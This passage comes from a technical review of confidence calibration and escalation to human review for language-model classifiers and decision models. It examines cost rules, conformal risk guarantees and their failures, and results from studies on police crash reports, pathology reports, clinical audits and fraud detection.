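The inference works only if removing the accuracy figure from the prompt leaves the model's threshold unchanged. A model might escalate less because the figure no longer draws attention to errors, and the method would count that as overconfidence. Some of the curves also rise and fall, so one escalation rate can correspond to several accuracies. The 66% is therefore evidence that models escalate too little when nobody tells them how accurate they are, but weaker evidence about what confidence they would state.

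Telling a model the costs of wrong answers and of escalating helped most when the model could also reason. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows how often the models then made the lower-cost choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
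|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The scoring treats all cases in a condition alike, so if accuracy in a condition is 70%, it always counts escalating as the right choice, even for an applicant whose approval is obvious. The test therefore measures whether a model can apply a cost rule to a group, not whether it can pick out the difficult cases within it.

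Fine-tuning produced nearly perfect scores for the same narrow skill. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the accuracy figure from the prompt, subtract it from 100%, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. Afterwards it made the right choice in 100% of cases on all four tasks, including the film task, which was not in the training data. (With costs worded in dollars, the score for hotel bookings was 98.3%.)

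Without the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because the test averages over six cost ratios from 2 to 50. A model that always assumed 80% would act at ratios of 2 and 4 and escalate at 8 and above, and would often be right without knowing anything about the case. At a ratio of 4, where the decision depends on the actual accuracy, the score was between 48% and 68%. Training had taught the model to use a reliable probability, which the support company doesn't have.

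Models did escalate when a case was openly a dilemma. In an extra test, six of the models predicted whom a survey respondent would want a self-driving car to save in a crash. They escalated 68% to 100% of these cases, with or without an accuracy figure. This means little for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which escalated most things anyway. Qwen3.5-9B is a better test because it is usually quick to act, and it escalated about 70%. But a choice between killing pedestrians and killing passengers is obviously hard, while the cancellation message looks like an ordinary complaint.

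### Learning when to escalate

A company with labelled cases can train a separate model to predict the classifier's errors. Bachar and colleagues did this for content moderation by combining several signals into one score. They left out features based on written reasoning because reasoning inflated confidence and harmed calibration. Cases marked "inconclusive evidence" go to senior reviewers, and those marked "inconclusive definition" prompt a change to the policy.

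The combined score separated right labels from wrong ones better than the best single score did for all seven language models tested on moderating English texts. The gain in AUROC was largest for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.84 to 0.93, and close to zero for GPT-4o. On short videos in 12 languages, AUROC improved for only three of nine models. The video training sets had about 800 examples, compared with about 3,500 for text, and the video test sets contained only 45 errors each.

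The reported savings are less convincing. A review cost 0.64 times as much as an error, so under the cost rule, a label should be escalated only if it has less than a 36% chance of being right. But the paper's formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. When a review catches an error, the formula leaves out the error's cost and also subtracts that cost from the total. With that formula, the best threshold on an accurate probability would be 68%.

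For GPT-4o-mini on text, the paper reports a cost of $38 with the combined score, $132 with the best single score and $127 if the system accepts every label. The published figures imply that the system escalated 148 labels, of which about 100 (68%) were wrong. If each error is counted once, the combined score's cost is roughly $120. This is slightly below $127 because review saves money only when more than 64% of the escalated labels are wrong. By the same calculation, the combined score saves nothing for the other six models.

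It is still much cheaper than the best single score, which would cost more than $200 for GPT-4o-mini. A threshold chosen with the correct formula would escalate fewer labels and probably save more. The same predictions would be far more valuable if errors cost many times as much as a review, as in the support example. An operator should work out the cost of doing nothing before adding an escalation system.

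### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

The cost rule needs an accurate probability, but an operator can also set a limit on errors and find a threshold that meets it, using any score at all. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this for language models that judge which of two texts is better. The method has four steps:

1. Collect a random sample of cases with human labels, called the calibration set.
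2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the model disagrees with the human label among the cases above it.
3. Compute the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with that count.
4. If it is below the limit, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among the cases the system accepts is at most α, the limit the operator chose. Here δ is the tolerated risk of having drawn a misleading calibration set. The guarantee assumes that calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from the same population. It doesn't require the scores to be calibrated, and a poor score only reduces the number of cases the system automates.

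Strict limits require many labelled cases. If the model makes no errors on n calibration cases, the upper limit in step 3 is 1 − δ^(1/n). With δ at 0.1, certifying an error rate of at most 2% takes at least 114 error-free cases. Certifying an error rate of at most 0.2%, as a score of 99.8% implies, takes at least 1,151.

Jung and colleagues compared this method with simply trusting the model's probabilities. They wanted GPT-4 to agree with people on at least 90% of the summary comparisons it judged. Accepting every judgement with a probability of 0.90 or more met that target in 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Using the threshold that just met the target on the calibration set, with no safety margin, worked in 47.5% of splits. The full method worked in 90.8%, above the 90% guaranteed by setting δ to 0.1, and judged 55.7% of the comparisons. On conversations with chatbots, where the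 target was 85% agreement, trusting the model's probabilities met the target in 0.1% of splits and the full method met it in 91.0%.

The full method also tried cheaper models first and used a better confidence score. To compute the score, each model judged a case five times, each time after reading examples of one annotator's choices, and the system averaged the probabilities. For GPT-4 on one data set, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Examples with random labels gave an error of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.705, so most of the improvement doesn't come from imitating real people.

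*LEC* (2025) describes bounds with this kind of safety margin as valid but often too conservative, and proposes a tighter one that limits the expected error rate. With the tighter bound, an operator can automate more cases but loses the assurance that the particular threshold in use is very likely to meet the limit.

If a classifier's error rate exceeds the allowed limit, any method must escalate a minimum share of cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives this minimum as (μ − α) / (1 − α), where μ is the error rate without escalation and α is the error limit. The minimum is enough only if every escalated label would have been wrong. If the company's labels are wrong 30% of the time and it wants at most 2% errors, people must see at least 0.28 / 0.98 = 28.6% of messages, even with a perfect confidence score. With real scores, the share is far higher.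 Kotte tested six open models on eight data sets with error limits of 5% to 20%, and the most successful of three bounds certified a threshold in 80 of 716 combinations.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers agreement with whatever labels the calibration set contains. Jung and colleagues used the majority label for the summaries. A company that calibrates on the majority label of its agents could certify the cancellation message as correctly filed under Billing.

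The system did tend to decline to judge contested cases. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each chatbot comparison. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority label for the cases the system declined, compared with 90.2% for those it accepted. The difference is modest, and annotators still disagreed a fair amount on the accepted cases.

The guarantee also covers only the average error rate over all accepted cases, which can be low even when a small group has many errors. Suppose the company automates 1,000 messages, of which 950 are clear, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 50 are ambiguous, with an error rate of 30%. That makes 4.75 + 15 = 19.75 expected errors, a rate of 1.975%, so a guarantee with a limit of 2% still holds. If the number of ambiguous messages later doubles to 100 in every 1,000, the overall error rate rises to 3.45% and the guarantee fails.

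Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, produced this failure with school science questions. They used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions to set a single threshold meant to keep the error rate within 10%, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B, 32% with Llama 3.1 8B and 15% with Gemma 3 4B. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, these figures fell to 0%, 0% and 11%.

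The shift in that test was somewhat artificial, because "hard" meant a low score from the model itself. When the researchers defined difficulty by another model's score, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, and separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%. Even when the mix did not change, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, above the δ of 5%. One likely reason is that the procedure picks the most lenient of 100 thresholds that passes, whereas Jung and colleagues stop at the first failure.

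Guarantees that cover every group at once leave more questions unanswered. Each extra group is another chance of a misleading calibration sample, so Salem and colleagues divide δ by the number of groups. They also recalibrate the general threshold on the questions that the group thresholds leave unanswered, which are harder than average. Their full method never exceeded the limit with Qwen3-4B or Llama when the mix stayed the same, but the share of questions answered fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama.

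Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, found that rare groups are the hardest to protect. The system predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 1,000 cases, and the court had done so in 89.8% of them. Saka set a separate threshold for each predicted outcome, with an accuracy floor of 95%. The system decided 14% of the cases automatically, with 96.8% accuracy, and sent a person 96.3% of the cases it would have gotten wrong.

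The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because sending 86% of cases to a person at random would catch about 86% of the errors. Language models scored only 200 of the 1,000 cases, so the result for the full set apparently comes from a much simpler model based on word frequencies.

The floor for "violation" failed in 1.5% of 200 random splits, but the floor for the rare outcome, "no violation", failed in 46%. Saka attributes this to the small number of such cases. That can't be the whole explanation, because with a valid bound, scarce data should lead to fewer automated decisions, and the floor should still fail in no more than 5% of splits. Some of the failures may be noise, since one or two errors among a handful of test cases are enough to push accuracy below 95%. Either way, the overall accuracy of 96.8% doesn't guarantee accuracy on the rare outcome.

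A guarantee also no longer holds when the system or its inputs change. In tests by Salem and colleagues, asking Qwen3-4B to reason before answering raised the error rate at the old threshold from 7.3% to 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Kotte moved thresholds from one data set to another in 16 tests where the classifier's error rate was above the limit. In 14 of them, the error rate among accepted cases also exceeded the limit.

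Separate thresholds can protect ambiguous cases only if the system can recognise which group a message belongs to when it arrives. The company could treat all messages that mention both a cancellation and a charge as one group and calibrate on the labels of randomly chosen agents. If those agents split 55 to 45, even predictions scored at 99.8% would be right only about half the time. No threshold would then meet a 2% error limit, so every message in the group would go to a person. But until someone notices that these messages divide the agents, they are averaged in with all the others.

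## Results from decision models and working review systems

TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first decision model, in September 2026, and other companies soon followed. A program sends the model a text and a list of questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers: yes or no, named options, or scores on an ordered scale.

Rafe and Das (2026) report in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* that TypeSafe describes Jev's training as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, with probabilities optimised against outcomes, and states that higher confidence means higher accuracy. That last claim is about ranking, so a badly calibrated score could satisfy it. TypeSafe has published no calibration results. It also has not disclosed its training data, so outsiders can't tell whose label counted as the outcome when people disagreed.

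According to Mallick and Roy (2026), in *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, the developers of Bespoke Labs' open model Nimble caution that its probabilities are normalised scores over the listed options, not calibrated estimates of the probability that an answer is right.

Yes-or-no questions avoid the forced choice between Billing and Cancellation. The support company could ask "Does the customer dispute a charge?" and "Does the customer report a failed cancellation?" The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1. If both were 0.99, the software could flag the message as fitting both categories and send it to a person. This would catch only the overlaps that the company had thought to ask about.

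### Jev on police crash reports

Rafe and Das had Jev answer 27 questions about each of 195,857 crash descriptions written by Texas police officers, for about 15 cents per thousand descriptions. Sixteen of the questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the officer wrote that a driver had been drinking.

To check the probabilities, three coders read 400 of the descriptions and answered 2,465 of the yes-or-no questions, with at least two coders on each. They used the same definitions as Jev and saw neither its probabilities nor each other's answers. They were instructed to label what the officer had written, even if something else had probably happened.

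Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0231, and its probabilities were not extreme enough. The curve that Rafe and Das fitted implies that the true answer was yes about 31% of the time when Jev gave 0.50, about 94% when it gave 0.90, and about 99.9% when it gave 0.99. Jev's highest probabilities were slightly too low on questions the coders could settle, which is the opposite of the usual finding for language models.

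An ECE of 0.0231 is less impressive than it looks, because most of the answers were an easy no. The true answer was yes for only 2.7% of the questions, and Jev gave yes an average probability of 4.8%. That difference of 2.1 percentage points accounts for nearly all of the ECE.

Platt scaling, fitted on half of the descriptions and tested on the other half, reduced the error to 0.0069. Each coder spent about 3.4 hours on the labels for this. Correcting individual questions separately helped in 10 of the 11 cases with enough data.

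Rafe and Das also asked two language models to state a probability for the same questions. A slope above 1 means the probabilities are not extreme enough, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

| Model | F1 | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.908 | 0.0231 | 1.63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 0.0282 | 2.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.0027 | 0.98 |

The most accurate model had the worst calibration, and the least accurate model had the best. Using a decision model or a more capable language model does not guarantee good probabilities, so an operator has to measure calibration. The comparison is not quite even because the language models could reason before answering and had more context.

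Jev returns probabilities only in steps of 0.01, which TypeSafe's documentation doesn't mention. It therefore can't return 0.998, and in 2.4 million answers it returned 1.00 only twice and never returned 0. An operator whose costs call for a threshold of 0.998 would have to review almost every answer when using the raw probabilities. Recalibration could raise the answers at 0.99 to about 0.999, but only all together.

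The steps also cause errors at low probabilities. Jev gave 0.12% of the descriptions a probability above 0.5 that a pregnant person was involved, but its average probability was 1.18%, mostly because it can't give a probability below 0.01. An agency that added up the probabilities to count such crashes would get about ten times too many.

### What Jev did with disputed answers

The coders disagreed or answered "unclear" on 49 of the 2,465 questions. Rafe and Das left these out of the accuracy and calibration figures but report the probabilities Jev gave for them.

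| Jev's probability of yes | Disputed or unclear answers |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | 9 |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 22 |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 17 |
| 0.95 or more | 1 |

Encouragingly, Jev was nearly certain on only one of the 49, and none came from the 1,200 questions in the sample to which it had given a probability below 0.05. A rule that sent every answer with a probability between 0.30 and 0.70 to a person would have caught 22 of the 49. It would also have required little reading, because less than 3% of the descriptions fall in that range for any one question, and at most 13% do for all 16 questions combined.

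However, the sample exaggerates the pattern. Rafe and Das chose many descriptions with middling probabilities, which are rare in the full set, so the sample would contain more disputes at those probabilities even if disputes were equally common at every level. The task also leaves little room for disagreement, because coders may label only what an officer wrote. They agreed on 99% of answers. Support agents, by contrast, have to decide what a customer needs.

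Recalibration makes the disputed answers look more certain. The correction uses only questions that the coders settled, so it spreads the probabilities out, much as fitting a temperature to majority labels does. The range from 0.30 to 0.70 becomes roughly 0.10 to 0.64. An operator who recalibrates must therefore also move the thresholds to keep finding the disputed answers.

Jev made its worst errors on two questions that the coders never disputed. When it gave a probability above 0.5 that someone in the crash wasn't wearing a seat belt, the description said so only 29% of the time. For crashes caused on purpose, the figure was 33%. Both figures are rough because each rests on five true cases, but they show that an average across questions can hide high error rates on some of them. For 90% of the accepted flags to be right, people would have to read only 0.8% of the descriptions Jev flagged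 across all questions, but 64% of those it flagged for seat belts and 72% for driving the wrong way.

The amount of review needed also depends on which labels are treated as correct. Rafe and Das repeated the calculation for nine questions, using the tick-box fields of the official crash form as the reference. People would then have to read essentially every flagged description for eight of the nine questions, whereas with the coders' labels as the reference, they would have to read about 5% or less for six of the nine. Officers often describe something in the text but leave the box empty, and the coders confirmed 59% of the flags that had no matching entry on the form. A company that tests a classifier against its old ticket labels could similarly end up paying for reviews it doesn't need.

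### Pathology reports and the share escalated

Mallick and Roy tested two open decision models, Nimble 9B and the smaller Tev1 4B from Together AI, on 1,113 pathology reports about mouth cancer. Each model answered 25 questions per report, such as the tumour's stage and whether it had invaded a nerve. The right answers came from a clinical database that a clinician and a pathologist had checked. Tev1 got 91.7% of the answers right and Nimble 86.2%.

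The probabilities were useful for deciding what to check. Tev1 had an AUROC of 0.844 and an ECE of 0.026, and Nimble had an AUROC of 0.878 and an ECE of 0.022.

| Model | Threshold | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right | Answers escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1 4B | 0.90 | 69.7% | 97.7% | 30.3% |
| Tev1 4B | 0.95 | 60.0% | 98.9% | 40.0% |
| Nimble 9B | 0.90 | 65.7% | 97.3% | 34.3% |
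| Nimble 9B | 0.95 | 58.0% | 98.6% | 42.0% |

At a threshold of 0.95, Tev1's accepted answers contained about 180 of its roughly 2,300 errors. A reviewer would see the other 92% of errors but would have to read more than 11,000 answers, about four in five of which were correct.

If reviewers never made mistakes, the combined accuracy would be 99.3%. If they were wrong on 5% of the answers they saw, it would be about 97.3%. GLM-5.3-flash, a stronger language model, got 98.6% right when it answered every question. Using it only where Tev1's answers fell below 0.94, which was 38% of the questions, gave a combined accuracy of 98.2%.

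Escalation saved work only if reviewers could check individual answers rather than whole reports. At every threshold from 0.80 upwards, at least 89% of the reports contained an answer that needed checking, so a hospital that sent back the whole report each time would still have people reading nearly every report.

Calibration was good on average, but on some questions a model was consistently wrong. Tev1's mean probability for its answers about bone invasion was 0.845, but only 50.3% of those answers were right. In 532 reports the surgeon had removed no bone, and the correct answer was "Bone not resected". Tev1 never chose that option and answered "Not involved" instead, in effect merging the two options, although these reports weren't ambiguous.

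In Mallick and Roy's figures, Tev1 made about 553 errors on the bone question, but only about 180 of its errors on all 25 questions together had a probability of 0.95 or more. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore have caught at least two thirds of the bone errors, though a threshold of 0.80 would probably have let many of them through. Mallick and Roy's conclusion that a probability threshold can't catch errors of this kind seems too strong. The better remedy is to test each question separately and not use the model on the ones it gets wrong.

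The reliability of a probability also depends on how the questions are sent. In a sample of 200 reports, Nimble's answer for tumour stage was right 49% of the time when all 25 questions were in one request, and 85% of the time when each request had two questions. Tev1's stage answers didn't change. Mallick and Roy suspect that Nimble's software puts all the questions into every prompt, so that their options compete with each other. A threshold that the support company had tested with one question per message might be useless after someone added ten more.

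Checks that ignore the probability can find further errors. Mallick and Roy wrote nine rules, for example that a patient with no cancer in the lymph nodes can't have a positive node count. Tev1's answers broke at least one rule in 91 reports, compared with 23 for the database itself. A support company could write similar rules, such as never filing a message under Billing alone if the account shows a cancellation request and a later charge.

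The database gives one answer per question, so the study can't show whether the models were less certain where pathologists disagree.

### Clinical audits with an option for ambiguity

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that could answer that a case was ambiguous. An AI agent searches a patient's record to answer an audit question, such as whether the kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. It returns "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous", and a stated confidence. Obtaining a missing test result could resolve a case that lacks data, but not one that is medically ambiguous.

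Sixteen agents answered 750 questions each. Their accuracy ranged from 66% to 76%, and the AUROC of their stated confidence ranged from 0.56 to 0.71. The Gemini models stated a confidence of 100% on up to 73% of cases. On the half of cases where they were most confident, they were right only 75% to 79% of the time.

For each agent, Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold, below which a clinician would review the verdict. They used the other half to test whether the agent and clinicians together would reach 76% accuracy with a statistical safety margin. No clinicians took part in the test, which assumed that they would get 90% of the reviewed cases right.

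The table shows six of the agents. The accuracy of accepted verdicts is calculated from the published totals. The last column gives the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the agent would still pass.

| Agent's model | Accuracy without review | AUROC | Sent to clinicians | Accuracy of accepted verdicts | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 82% | 69.0% |
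| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 84% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 78% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 0.645 | 41.6% | 72% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 75% | fails at any level |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | none accepted | 76.0% |

Chatrath and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate but needed very different amounts of review, mainly because of how well each model's confidence distinguished its errors from its correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and none was a workable threshold, so clinicians would have to review every case.

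The 76% target is low for clinical work, and the weak point is the accepted verdicts, of which about 16% from Claude Sonnet 5 and about 22% from GPT-5.4 were wrong. Much of the overall improvement comes from the clinicians' assumed skill. With GPT-5.4, selecting cases for review at random would still have given a combined accuracy of about 80%, compared with 83% when they were selected by the model's confidence.

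Only 27 of the 750 cases were medically ambiguous, so they hardly affect these results. An agent could get all 27 wrong and lose less than four percentage points of accuracy, so it could pass the test while failing on the cases that most need a clinician.

The escalation rule also ignores which verdict the agent gave. If the agent answers "medically ambiguous" with high confidence, the system accepts the verdict without human review. That makes sense for an audit, where "ambiguous" is a finding to record. In customer support, someone still has to decide what to do for the customer, so a company should send every case labelled ambiguous to a person, however confident the model is, and use the confidence threshold for the rest.

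### A fraud investigator that never escalated

An agent may ignore the option to escalate even when all of its cases are difficult. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested this with simulated money transfers. A conventional classifier gave each transfer a fraud score between 0 and 1. Sharma then took 60 transfers with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent, and passed them to an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B. The agent could look up the transfer, the classifier's score and the main factors behind it, the accounts involved and similar past cases. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and explain its answer in writing.

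The agent never chose "escalate". It was right on 39 of the 60 transfers, while calling every transfer with a score of 0.5 or more fraud would have been right on 43. The agent departed from that rule eight times, and six of those changes were mistakes. With so few changes, a six-to-two split could easily be chance, so the test doesn't prove that the agent made decisions worse, but it gives no sign that the agent made them better.

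In all eight changes, the classifier's score indicated fraud, but the agent answered "not fraud" because the transfer looked more like a past legitimate one. In one case, the agent called the score of 0.677 the strongest piece of evidence but still answered "not fraud" for a transfer that was fraudulent. Sharma found that the agent often gave a coherent explanation when it was wrong.

After seeing the results, Sharma tried a rule that sent a case to a person when the agent contradicted the classifier and the score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule escalated two of the 60 cases, both of them errors, and missed the other 19 errors.

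A looser rule would not have helped much. Escalating all eight disagreements would have caught six errors, but the agent and the classifier gave the same wrong answer in the other 15 errors, so comparing their answers could not reveal them. The agent had read the classifier's score before deciding, which made agreement more likely and less informative.

The score was also easy for an agent or a person to mistake for a probability. In the full test data, an earlier version of the classifier gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8 to 103,165 transfers, and only 184 of them (0.18%) were fraudulent. Because fraud is so rare, Sharma had given it extra weight when training the classifiers, which pushes the scores up. A transfer with a score of 0.677 therefore had far less than a 67.7% chance of being fraudulent in ordinary traffic.

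### Showing reviewers the model's label

None of these four studies measured how people decide after seeing the model's answer. Rafe and Das hid Jev's probabilities from their coders. Mallick and Roy assumed that reviewers make no mistakes, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are 90% accurate, and no person reviewed Sharma's escalated cases. In a working system, the reviewer usually sees the model's label, and often its confidence and an explanation.

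The results of the clinical audits depend heavily on how accurately clinicians review cases. If seeing a confident verdict made clinicians accept more of the agents' errors, and their accuracy on reviewed cases fell from 90% to 75%, only five of the 16 agents would still pass at their chosen thresholds. GPT-5.4 would fail, even though its answers and confidence were unchanged.

The support company can reduce the risk by asking agents to choose a label before they see the model's. A disagreement is then informative because the agent judged the message independently. This takes longer than confirming a suggestion, so it makes most sense for escalated messages, where the model's label is least reliable.

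Hiding the label matters even more when the company checks a random sample of confident cases. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 messages at 99.8% and gets 300 wrong, but reviewers who see "Billing, 99.8%" notice only half of the errors. The company would record an error rate of 15% instead of 30%. If it used those reviews to recalibrate the classifier, the new probability would be 85%, although only 70% of the labels are right.
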